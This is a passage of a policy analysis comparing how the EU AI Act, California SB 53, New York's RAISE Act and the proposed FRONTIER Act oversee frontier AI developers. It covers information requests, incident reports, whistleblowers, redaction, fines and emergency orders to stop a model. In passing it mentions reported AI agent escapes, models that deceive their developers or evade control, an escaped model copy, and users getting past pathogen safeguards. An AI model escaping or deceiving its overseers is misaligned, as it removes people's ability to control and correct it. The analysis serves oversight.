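The Commission sent its first requests for information three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. One set concerned security, external evaluations, and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

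It isn't certain how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that providers who don't respond face fines. But Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under the Act's rules for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. A company would be taking a risk by assuming that the same applies to general-purpose models.

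In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after finding their voluntary answers insufficient. It asked how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

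These replies are still the companies' own accounts. An open letter from three civil society groups, which Uuk summarises, urged the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute use and evaluation results. The Commission has added 38 people to the AI Office, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Until the Commission evaluates a model under Article 92, nobody will know how well its access rights work against a reluctant provider.

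### Incident reports

Evaluators carry out checks when they choose to or when their contracts require it. Officials depend on the developer to report anything that happens between checks. California's deadlines below come from the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and New York's come from Governor Hochul's announcement when she signed the RAISE Act.

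| Text | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident; loss of control or theft of weights counts only if it causes death or injury | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident, with the same condition | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
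| EU AI Act (in force) | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | Critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt | Under Secretary of Commerce; law enforcement in urgent cases | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The attack on Hugging Face would have counted as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, and OpenAI would have had three days to report it. The attack apparently injured nobody, so California's loss-of-control clause wouldn't apply, though the state's clause on models that deceive their developers might. The FRONTIER Act's short deadline is reasonable because officials mostly need an early warning, and a developer can amend its report later if it hasn't found out what went wrong by then.

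The EU's trigger for reporting is the least clear. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express. But OpenAI filed no formal report on the later "RubyGems" incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article added that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Companies that have to judge whether their own incidents are serious enough to report will be tempted not to report them.

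All the deadlines share a weakness because they start only when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic discovered its three incidents by going back through its records. A company that never reviews its records may never have anything to report, so a diligent developer looks worse than a careless one. Legislators could start the deadlines when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident, and require developers to monitor their test runs.

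Reports on internal use are due whether or not there has been an incident. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify in writing. The FRONTIER Act would impose nearly the same duty, but any other schedule would need the Under Secretary's agreement. The developer writes the summary itself, and in three months it could finish a model, use it throughout the company and release it. Requiring a notice when internal use of a new model begins would be more useful.

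### Whistleblowers

When a company doesn't look for problems, or looks but doesn't report what it finds, an employee may be the only other source of information. California forbids frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the law. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves and ask a court for an injunction, whereas only the attorney general can enforce the rest of the Act. Developers must also set up an internal channel for reports and tell covered employees about their rights.

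The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the sales team who learned the results of the pathogen trial wouldn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but the company followed its own framework, so there may be no breach to report. Frontier developers' staff most need protection when they disclose dangers that are legal, as this engineer would.

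The FRONTIER Act has no protection against retaliation. The June draft included it in section 113, as DLA Piper noted and an FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) advertised. The July bill kept only a confidential channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. The Under Secretary must review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public. Confidentiality gives little protection if only a few people knew about the incident, because the company can work out who reported it. The EU also has a confidential whistleblower tool, and the AI Act extends the EU's general rules against retaliation to people who report violations of the Act.

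Restoring section 113 would burden developers very little unless they planned to punish someone for reporting. It should cover all employees and contractors, and protect reports of serious danger as well as illegality.

### Publication and redaction

Much of what evaluators and officials learn would never become public. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each IVO report. It could redact only as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy, and would have to describe and justify each redaction.

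The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide, and could read the full report privately first. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the redaction fails this review, though the Attorney General could presumably go to court to have the passage published. Journalists, researchers and the IVO couldn't challenge a redaction. They also couldn't get the report through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts it.

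The bill doesn't even provide this review for safety frameworks, model reports or compliance audits. The company in the example could black out the trial results in its model report "to protect public safety", and outsiders would have no procedure for objecting. The Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy. But the Attorney General, who might have to sue the company, would be entitled only to the redacted version of its compliance audit.

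The EU puts more of the burden on the company. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can make a company justify its confidentiality claims document by document, and can treat the information as not confidential if it doesn't. The Commission can also overrule a claim because of an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company a week to object. But these rules mostly determine what an accused provider and its outside lawyers may see, and don't entitle the public to read the file.

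Some secrecy is justified. A report that explains how to get past the pathogen filter would help others do so until the company fixes it. Weights are even more sensitive, since a thief who copies them has the whole model. If each organisation holding a copy has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, giving copies to five evaluators raises the chance of a leak from 1% to nearly 6%. That is a strong reason to make evaluators work on the developer's premises, but a weak reason to refuse them access. Companies also worry about competitors. Some in the industry objected to the June draft's auditing and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

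The developer makes the redactions, and the passages that would embarrass it are often in the same paragraphs as those that would help an attacker. If outsiders can't read the evidence, other scientists can't find mistakes in an evaluation, and the public can't tell whether officials ignored a warning. The Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress on incidents, due from January 2028, wouldn't help much, because it would contain only anonymised totals.

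Publishing an IVO's conclusions is seldom dangerous. An attacker gains almost nothing from reading that a model's safeguards against help with pathogens are inadequate, though the list of prompts that defeated them would be very useful. Congress could therefore forbid developers to redact an IVO's conclusions, have the IVO write the public summary, and require publication of the technical details once the weakness no longer exists.

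## Corrective action and fines after an adverse finding

Suppose the IVO concludes that the pathogen model's safeguards are inadequate but doesn't think a catastrophe is imminent. It recommends holding the model back until the filter works. Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, this starts a month of letters and reports, each with its own deadline.

| Step | After a regular report | After a supplemental report |
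|---|---|---|
| IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developer tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations | By day 14 | By day 7 |
| IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is adequate | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
| Developer reports to the Under Secretary and includes the opinion | By day 30 | By day 21 |
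| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report | By day 30 | Not required |

The IVO must send a supplemental report between regular reports to withdraw a favourable finding that no longer holds. It must also send one if its earlier recommendations would no longer be enough, or if something in the developer's day-30 report has become inaccurate or misleading. The IVO must also assess whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary can separately order an assessment to check whether the developer has carried out the recommendations.

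The timetable does not delay the release. The company could put the model on sale on day 1, four weeks before its report to the Under Secretary was due. The company can also list actions it "intends to take", and the bill sets no date for finishing them.

The flow of information has gaps too. The IVO gives its opinion on the company's plan only to the company, so the Under Secretary may not learn until day 30 that the IVO rejected the plan on day 21. The day-30 report must contain the safety framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion, but it needn't contain the plan. If the company promises the IVO to have the filter on by day 40 but leaves that promise out of the report, breaking it doesn't by itself oblige the IVO to send a supplemental report. The public gets neither the plan nor the opinion. The Under Secretary could require the plan by regulation, and Congress could have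 the IVO send its opinion to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, as it does with its reports.

### Refusing the fix

On day 14 the company could write that it disagrees with the IVO and intends to do nothing. On day 21 the IVO would reply that this is inadequate. The company would forward that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish the redacted report, both on time, and keep selling the model.

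It is hard to find a violation in any of this. The fines in the section on IVOs apply to a developer that fails to retain an IVO, denies it access, misses a step in the timetable, refuses an assessment ordered by the Under Secretary, or doesn't publish a report. They also apply to material misstatements and omissions in the day-30 report, but not to refusing to make the fix. An open refusal is therefore safer for the company than a promise to the Under Secretary that it doesn't mean to keep.

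The government could argue that the section requires developers to take corrective action. The same section says that all "corrective action obligations under this section" apply to models used internally, which suggests that its drafters thought they had created such obligations. A developer must also describe its actions "to implement" the recommendations, and a letter describing no actions arguably doesn't meet that requirement. But the section's only express obligations about corrective action are to describe it, judge it and report on it.

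The government's position is weaker still because an IVO can keep its licence after a failure caused by the developer's "failure to implement such corrective actions". The drafters therefore foresaw that a developer might refuse, and they specified what would happen to the evaluator. A court would probably hesitate to impose fines of $1 million a day for breaking a duty that Congress had the chance to write down but didn't.

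### Whether regulations could close the gap

The bill requires the Under Secretary to issue rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This may well not be the missing duty, because the clause is in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs. "Corrective action" appears next to "loss of license", so the clause could easily mean that an IVO with poor methods must correct them or lose its licence. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* also lists the clause among the rules for IVOs.

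The other reading has some support, because everywhere else in the bill "corrective action" means something a developer does. Even so, developers would face no fine for breaking a rule that required them to carry out fixes, because the fines in the section on IVOs punish violations of listed parts of that section, and the rulemaking section has no penalties of its own. A company would also point to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow".

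The minimum requirements for safety frameworks are a better route. The Under Secretary could require every very large developer's framework to include a promise to carry out the IVO's recommendations, or an alternative that the IVO accepts, before releasing the model. Since developers must comply with their frameworks, breaking the promise would violate section 4, which carries its own fines of up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction ordering the developer to comply.

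The list of subjects that a framework must cover gives this some support. It includes how a developer uses third parties to assess its safeguards, how it decides whether to release a model, and what prompts it to update the framework. A rule that an adverse finding must prompt an update would be fairly safe from legal challenge. A rule that the developer must obey the finding is more open to challenge because a company can argue, as it can against minimum requirements in general, that the Under Secretary may regulate only what a framework discloses. It would also be awkward to make a private evaluator's advice binding before anyone knows what it is.

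So a determined Under Secretary could probably narrow the gap, but not close it with any certainty.

A company that refused would still face commercial and legal pressure. Unless it managed to redact the IVO's conclusion, its customers could read it, and some might leave. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, already advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. If the model later contributed to an outbreak, the victims' lawyers would start with the IVO's report. These pressures work best on a company that sells to banks and hospitals and expects to still be in business when a lawsuit comes, and less well in the month before a launch that the company thinks it can't delay.

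### Turning advice into an order

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promoted the IVO model, welcomed the bill on the day it was introduced, but also asked for tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Trahan's outline of 19 November would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). How this power would work depends largely on the missing text, such as whether an official must hear from the developer before issuing an order and how long the developer has to comply.

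Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

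In the pathogen case, the company would have to wait for the filter before launching, which gives it a strong reason to finish the work quickly. That incentive is weaker once a model is on sale. The review applies before the first release and after substantial modifications, so a danger discovered six months after release might not trigger another review. The bill also gives the NSA's advice much more force than an IVO's, which makes it more important that the NSA justify each recommendation.

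The EU already has a power of this kind. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request mitigation measures from a provider when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. If the provider offers commitments during discussions with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding. It could then hold a company that keeps postponing a promised filter to the date the company committed to.

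Congress could borrow most of this in a few lines. A developer would have to carry out each recommended fix, or another that the IVO considers adequate, by a date set in the IVO's opinion. A developer that objected could ask the Under Secretary to decide within two weeks, and a model not already on sale would stay off the market until then. A public official would be responsible for any compulsion, with the IVO supplying the technical judgement.

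### Automatic consequences for banks

An official with the power to order a fix may still not use it. American bank regulators had strong powers in the 1980s and were slow to use them. In 1991 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 cases and found that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of them. GAO's *Bank Supervision* also found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers against capital problems, and did not improve when regulators chose milder ones. Tougher action may not have caused the improvement, because regulators may have been toughest with banks they thought they could save.

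The GAO recommended a "tripwire system", in which specific unsafe practices would require regulators to act promptly and forcefully. Later that year, Congress created a regime called prompt corrective action, which relies mainly on a bank's capital. Capital is roughly the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. As the ratio of capital to assets falls, set restrictions take effect. A bank below the minimum must submit a plan to restore its capital and must limit its growth. If its capital falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must generally appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days.

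Congress meant these provisions to correct the weak oversight of the 1980s, as GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) explained. Congress also told regulators to write safety standards on matters other than capital. But the automatic consequences depended on capital, even though the GAO had complained in 1991 that regulators already focused on capital instead of whatever was depleting it.

The regime's hardest test was the financial crisis that began in 2007. By mid-2011 more than 300 insured institutions had failed, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). The capital triggers did little to save troubled banks or contain the cost, because capital lags behind other signs of trouble (American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*). A bank can make bad property loans for years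 while its capital looks healthy, and by the time the losses appear in its accounts, it may be too late to save the bank.

Regulators seem to have done what the law required. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's inspector general, found that they had implemented the regime appropriately, and it blamed the suddenness of the downturn and the limits of a framework based on capital. So the 1991 law may well have cured the reluctance to act, but it made regulators act on a measure of capital that changed too late. The GAO concluded that a modified version would work better, and did not call for a return to discretion.

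AI has no equivalent of a capital ratio, and the obvious substitutes would also lag. A count of reported incidents, for example, rises only after something has gone wrong. A test-score threshold would trigger action earlier, but scores can differ enormously depending on the scoring method, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol did.

A better trigger for AI might be the IVO's written opinion that the developer's plan is inadequate. Anybody can tell whether such an opinion exists and how old it is. From the date of the opinion, the law could bar the developer from offering the model to new customers or connecting it to new tools. If the problem remained after 30 days, the developer would have to withdraw the capability in question. The Under Secretary could lift either restriction, but only in writing and with reasons. Delay would then hurt the developer, which it does not do under the present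 bill.

The drawback of automatic consequences is that every adverse opinion would hurt the developer, so an IVO that the developer chose and pays might describe a serious weakness as minor to avoid triggering the restrictions. This would make it even more important for someone else to assign the IVO. Mistaken opinions would also do more harm, so the developer would need a fast way to challenge an opinion.

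### The size of the fines

The size of the ordinary penalties varies more than the duties they enforce. These figures exclude the much higher penalties for defying an emergency order. California's figures come from the National Law Review, and New York's come from Governor Hochul's announcement of the RAISE Act.

| Text | Maximum ordinary fine | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | $1 million per violation, for large developers | State attorney general, by suing |
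| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general, by suing |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (in force) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
| FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately; $10,000 a day for failing to register | US Attorney General, or the attorney general of a state that opts in, by suing |

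Suppose the company with the pathogen model has revenue of $47 billion a year. California's maximum fine for a single violation, $1 million, would be hardly noticeable, because the company takes in that much about every 11 minutes. A year-long violation of the FRONTIER Act could cost it $365 million, or 0.8% of revenue. The EU's maximum would be $1.41 billion, which the FRONTIER Act's daily fine would take almost four years to reach.

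Whether a fine deters depends on what the company gains by breaking the law. Let *G* be that gain, *F* the fine and *q* the probability of having to pay it. A company that cares only about money will comply if

*q* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose the law did require this company to wait a month for the filter, which would cost it $200 million in sales. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine for one 30-day violation could be at most $30 million, so releasing the model early would be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would deter the company if it thought it had more than about a 14% chance of paying it in full. A daily fine of around 5% of the company's daily revenue would roughly cancel the gain from releasing a month early, if the company were certain to pay.

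Fixed amounts are also hard on smaller companies. A developer that only just meets the bill's revenue test for large developers takes in about $17 million a year, so a $365 million fine would be more than 20 times its annual revenue. Judges would presumably impose less, since the figures are maximums, but a percentage would rely less on their leniency. The EU's version is also flawed, because it uses turnover in the preceding financial year. If a company took in $12 billion last year and $47 billion this year, the maximum fine is only $360 million.

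The registration fine is the weakest. A large developer could stay unregistered for a year for $3.65 million, which this company takes in every 41 minutes. The general fine for violating section 4, up to $1 million a day, probably wouldn't apply even though registration is part of that section, because courts usually prefer a specific penalty to a general one.

For the largest developers, the injunctions matter more than the fines. If a company refuses a court order to hand over its records, the court can hold it in contempt, which the company can't treat as a routine business expense. But a court can only order what the law requires, and the law doesn't require the company to carry out the fix.

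### Who can bring a case

Every American text relies on attorneys general to enforce it, and they are politicians or political appointees with many other cases. Under SB 53, a rival company, a researcher or a worried customer can only complain to the attorney general's office. The law's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer faces none for failing to report an incident.

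The FRONTIER Act's IVO can refer violations to the US Attorney General and to the state attorneys general who have opted in. But it doesn't have to, and it might choose not to in order to keep the developer as a client. The state attorneys general would receive the IVO's regular and supplemental reports, but nobody has to send them the developer's day-30 report, even though they could sue over a misstatement in it.

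State attorneys general could also lose control of a case that they brought first. They must normally notify the US Attorney General before suing. If the US Attorney General then sues over the same violations, the state's case stops and can resume only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding resolution on the merits. This is sensible insofar as a company shouldn't have to defend the same conduct in several courts at once or pay for it repeatedly. But a federal administration that wanted to protect a developer could file its own case, delay it, and settle it cheaply. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the state's case resume if the federal one hasn't reached trial within a year.

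### Enforcement up to December 2026

Only California and the European Commission have been able to use these penalties so far, and the Commission only since August. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached formal proceedings by early December. Any fine would come after proceedings had begun and the companies had seen the file and answered the Commission's case.

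## Emergency orders to stop a model

Fines come months after a violation, and by then an outbreak or a runaway cyberattack may be over. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would therefore let the Secretary of Commerce order a frontier developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order wouldn't require a violation, so the Secretary could issue one even if the developer had fully followed its safety framework.

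Suppose the company is selling the pathogen model, and its IVO discovers that one user keeps getting past the safeguards and asking how to grow a particular virus in large quantities. If the IVO determines that the safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The 72 hours start only when the IVO makes that determination, so a reluctant IVO can delay the referral by running more tests first.

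Only very large developers must have an IVO, but the Secretary's power covers every frontier developer. A warning about a smaller company would have to come from an incident report, an employee or the press. Incident reports go to the Under Secretary, who doesn't have to pass them on. The Secretary can act without a referral and isn't required to act after receiving one.

### From a provisional order to a final one

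The Secretary has to start with a provisional order, because the bill allows a final order only while a provisional one is in effect. For a provisional order, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but needs neither the Under Secretary's agreement nor a technical assessment.

Before issuing the order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice, some form of hearing and a chance to fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum notice period. With a day's notice, the company in the example could block the user and turn off all answers about growing viruses, and the Secretary might then decide not to issue the order. If the danger is too close to allow any notice, the Secretary can skip it, but must explain why in writing when serving the order and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to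 fix the problem.

For a final order, the Secretary must make an actual finding and set out the facts and main reasons in writing. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a department that published none could shut down a model for 90 days without a technical assessment. A deadline for publishing the methods would remove this incentive not to publish them.

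A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a new finding on the current facts for each renewal. Keeping a model off the market for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. The Secretary must lift the order early, in whole or in part, if the criteria stated in it are met or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order. The developer can apply to have the order lifted early, in whole or in part, and must get an answer within 14 days.

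### Five days to issue a final order

The provisional stage has a tight timetable.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Deadline for sending a copy to four committees of Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to apply for an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide an application made on day 10 |
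| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | Latest date on which the first final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

If the developer doesn't apply for a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order at any time from day 11 until the provisional order lapses, a window of nearly five weeks. If the developer applies on day 10, the Secretary must decide the application before issuing a final order and may take until day 40, which would leave five days to issue the order. Deciding sooner adds little time, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the decision. A decision on day 20, for example, would give the Secretary until day 27.

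The bill allows ten days to apply, 30 to decide and seven to issue the final order. These periods add up to 47 days, so the 45-day limit cuts off the last two.

If the deadline passes without a decision, the provisional order lapses. The Secretary can then no longer issue a final order, and can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. Suppose the hearing officer falls ill and the decision comes on day 46. The company could put the model back on sale that day with the same weakness in its safeguards, and the Secretary couldn't stop it until new facts emerged. A provisional order should therefore stay in effect while a hearing is unfinished, up to a fixed limit such as day 60. The developer could lose up to 15 more days of sales, but a dangerous model would no longer return to the market just because a decision was late.

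### What an order can restrict

An order can shut down the whole model or restrict only certain people, purposes or ways of getting access. It can also apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. In the pathogen case, the Secretary could bar the company from answering virology questions from users whose identity it hasn't checked, until the filter passes a specified test. Unrelated uses, such as accounting, could continue. The order must describe any fix that would end the imminent risk, but the Secretary can issue it even if no fix exists.

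Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model. These include versions that the developer has fine-tuned, merged with another model, or compressed by storing the weights less precisely or deleting some of them. Without this rule, a company could make a small change and release the result under a new name.

The order also covers new models trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations (the numbers it computes while processing a question). This rule matters because training a smaller model on a large model's outputs can transfer much of the large model's knowledge. But it applies only to models developed after the Secretary serves the order. If the company had finished a smaller copy the week before, the order would cover that copy only if the Secretary found out about it and named it.

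Under these rules, an order also covers a repaired model, because a repaired model is a modified one. If the company retrains the model to refuse questions about growing viruses, the repaired version stays under the order until the Secretary lifts it, which may take 14 days from the application. An order that suspends "development" could forbid the retraining itself. A well-written order would exempt repair work and apply only to versions that lack the safeguard.

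The order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with them. It would probably cover a cloud company that knowingly kept hosting the model for the developer, but not a stranger who had downloaded published weights before the order, or a rival that had trained its own model on the model's outputs. The power is therefore much more useful when the developer has not published the model's weights.

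Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting separately. For the company with $47 billion in revenue, that is about 8% of daily revenue. A month of defiance would cost $300 million, more than the $200 million in sales the company would lose by waiting a month for the filter. But if the suspended model brought in half of the company's revenue, about $64 million a day, the company would lose less by paying the fine than by obeying the order. The bill therefore also makes it a crime to wilfully violate an order or direct someone else to, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to 10 years in prison, a penalty that executives can't pass on to shareholders.

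### Whether the danger or the harm must be near

All of this depends on the meaning of "imminent". The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition requires only the risk to be near, even if the harm is far off. A house with faulty wiring is at risk of fire today, though the fire may be ten years away or never happen.

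The two readings give very different results.

| Situation | If only the danger must be near | If the harm must be near |
|---|---|---|
| The pathogen model is on sale, and nobody knows of any misuse | Covered, if the risk is material | Probably not covered |
| A user with a laboratory is growing a virus with the model's help | Covered | Covered |
| A model in training will probably gain the same ability in two months | Probably covered, as "impending" | Not covered |
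| A copy of a model has escaped onto outside servers but done no damage | Covered, if it could do enough damage | Depends on what it seems likely to do next |

On the first reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing to "catastrophic risk". If the evaluator's estimate of a 1 in 500 annual probability of a man-made outbreak counts as a material risk, that risk is present from the day the model goes on sale, and the Secretary could suspend the model and renew the order for as long as the risk remained. An official could use this power to run something close to a licensing system, in which no model with dangerous abilities stayed on the market without the Secretary's consent.

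On the second reading, the Secretary could hardly ever act in time. The same probability is about 1 in 6,000 over a month, which few people would call an imminent outbreak. The Secretary would need evidence of a particular plot or an attack under way, and the people involved would try to hide that evidence.

Some American case law supports the first reading. Federal waste law allows lawsuits over waste that may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that the threat must be present now, though people may not feel its impact until later. The structure of the FRONTIER Act's emergency power also supports this reading. The Secretary must normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and can renew an order every 90 days. These rules would make little sense if the power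 covered only disasters expected within days.

Other parts of the bill support the second reading. When an IVO sends a supplemental report because safeguards no longer suffice, it must assess separately whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk. If every existing risk counted as imminent, the answer would nearly always be yes. The IVO would also have to send the Secretary a referral within 72 hours for almost every serious weakness in a model on sale, and the slower timetable of letters and reports would have little purpose. The drafters evidently thought a model could be too dangerous without posing an imminent risk.

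A court might also give weight to the ordinary meaning of the defined term, and people ordinarily use "imminent" for things that are about to happen. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court gave weight to the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" when it refused to apply the term to a woman's attempt to give a rival a rash, although the chemicals fitted the statutory definition. The first reading still seems slightly stronger, because it fits the definition's wording better.

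Congress could avoid years of litigation by borrowing the definition of imminent danger from the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977. Under that law, a condition in a mine is an imminent danger if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously hurt somebody before it can be fixed. An AI law could define a danger as imminent if there is a material chance that the harm will happen, or become impossible to prevent, before the developer removes the risk.

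In the pathogen case, a user could obtain full instructions during the month before the filter is ready, and a later filter could not take them back. So the Secretary could suspend the relevant answers for that month but not afterwards. Under the same test, the emergency power would also cover a company that refuses to fix its safeguards, because the harm could then happen before any fix.

### The other proposals and the EU

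Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act would give the final decision on stopping a model to a federal judge in Washington. The Department of Commerce couldn't shut down a model by itself even if it determined that the risk was imminent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The draft uses the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act. But the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, so the draft doesn't seem to cover models that help with chemical or nuclear weapons.

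The evaluator's 72 hours also start at different points in the two texts. According to CNA, the AEGIS draft requires the evaluator to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing its assessment. If that is accurate, an evaluator that found such a risk on the third day of a six-week assessment could wait more than five weeks to report it. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start when the evaluator reaches its conclusion, which is better.

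The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* notes that reporters had remarked on how high the AEGIS thresholds are, and quotes Anthropic's description of the policies as "sensible". Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents that leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power could still be useful, because the thresholds concern harm that a model might do, not harm it has already done. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, so any objection to them applies to that bill too. The AEGIS power is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's because its list of causes is shorter and it requires a judge.

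According to Reuters, the Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies to be able to challenge the decision in federal court. They were still discussing how much power the government should have. No text had appeared by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Newsquawk, a market-news service relaying a Punchbowl report, attributed the delay to disagreements with Anthropic and said the dispute was between disclosure of risks and continuing powers for Commerce to seek injunctions. This account is second-hand, but it fits the AEGIS draft.

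Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue emergency orders, but the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident such as a loss of control, or after a model's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*).

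These figures are much lower than in the other US proposals, but they refer to harm that has already happened. If the pathogen model helped start an outbreak, at least ten people might have to die before Homeland Security could act, unless the case also involved a loss of control. Lieu's office describes the power more broadly, as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes it as applying "when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm", with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The bill covers only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

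The EU's power under Article 93 is the only one of these already in force. Besides asking for mitigation measures, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict access to a model on the market, withdraw it or recall it, with the same threat of a fine. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" to ask for mitigation measures, but Article 93 doesn't expressly require one for withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. So the Commission arguably has to show more to demand mitigation, such as a better filter, than to demand withdrawal, though a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for withdrawal because it is the harsher measure.

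| Text | Who decides | On what showing | How fast | How long |
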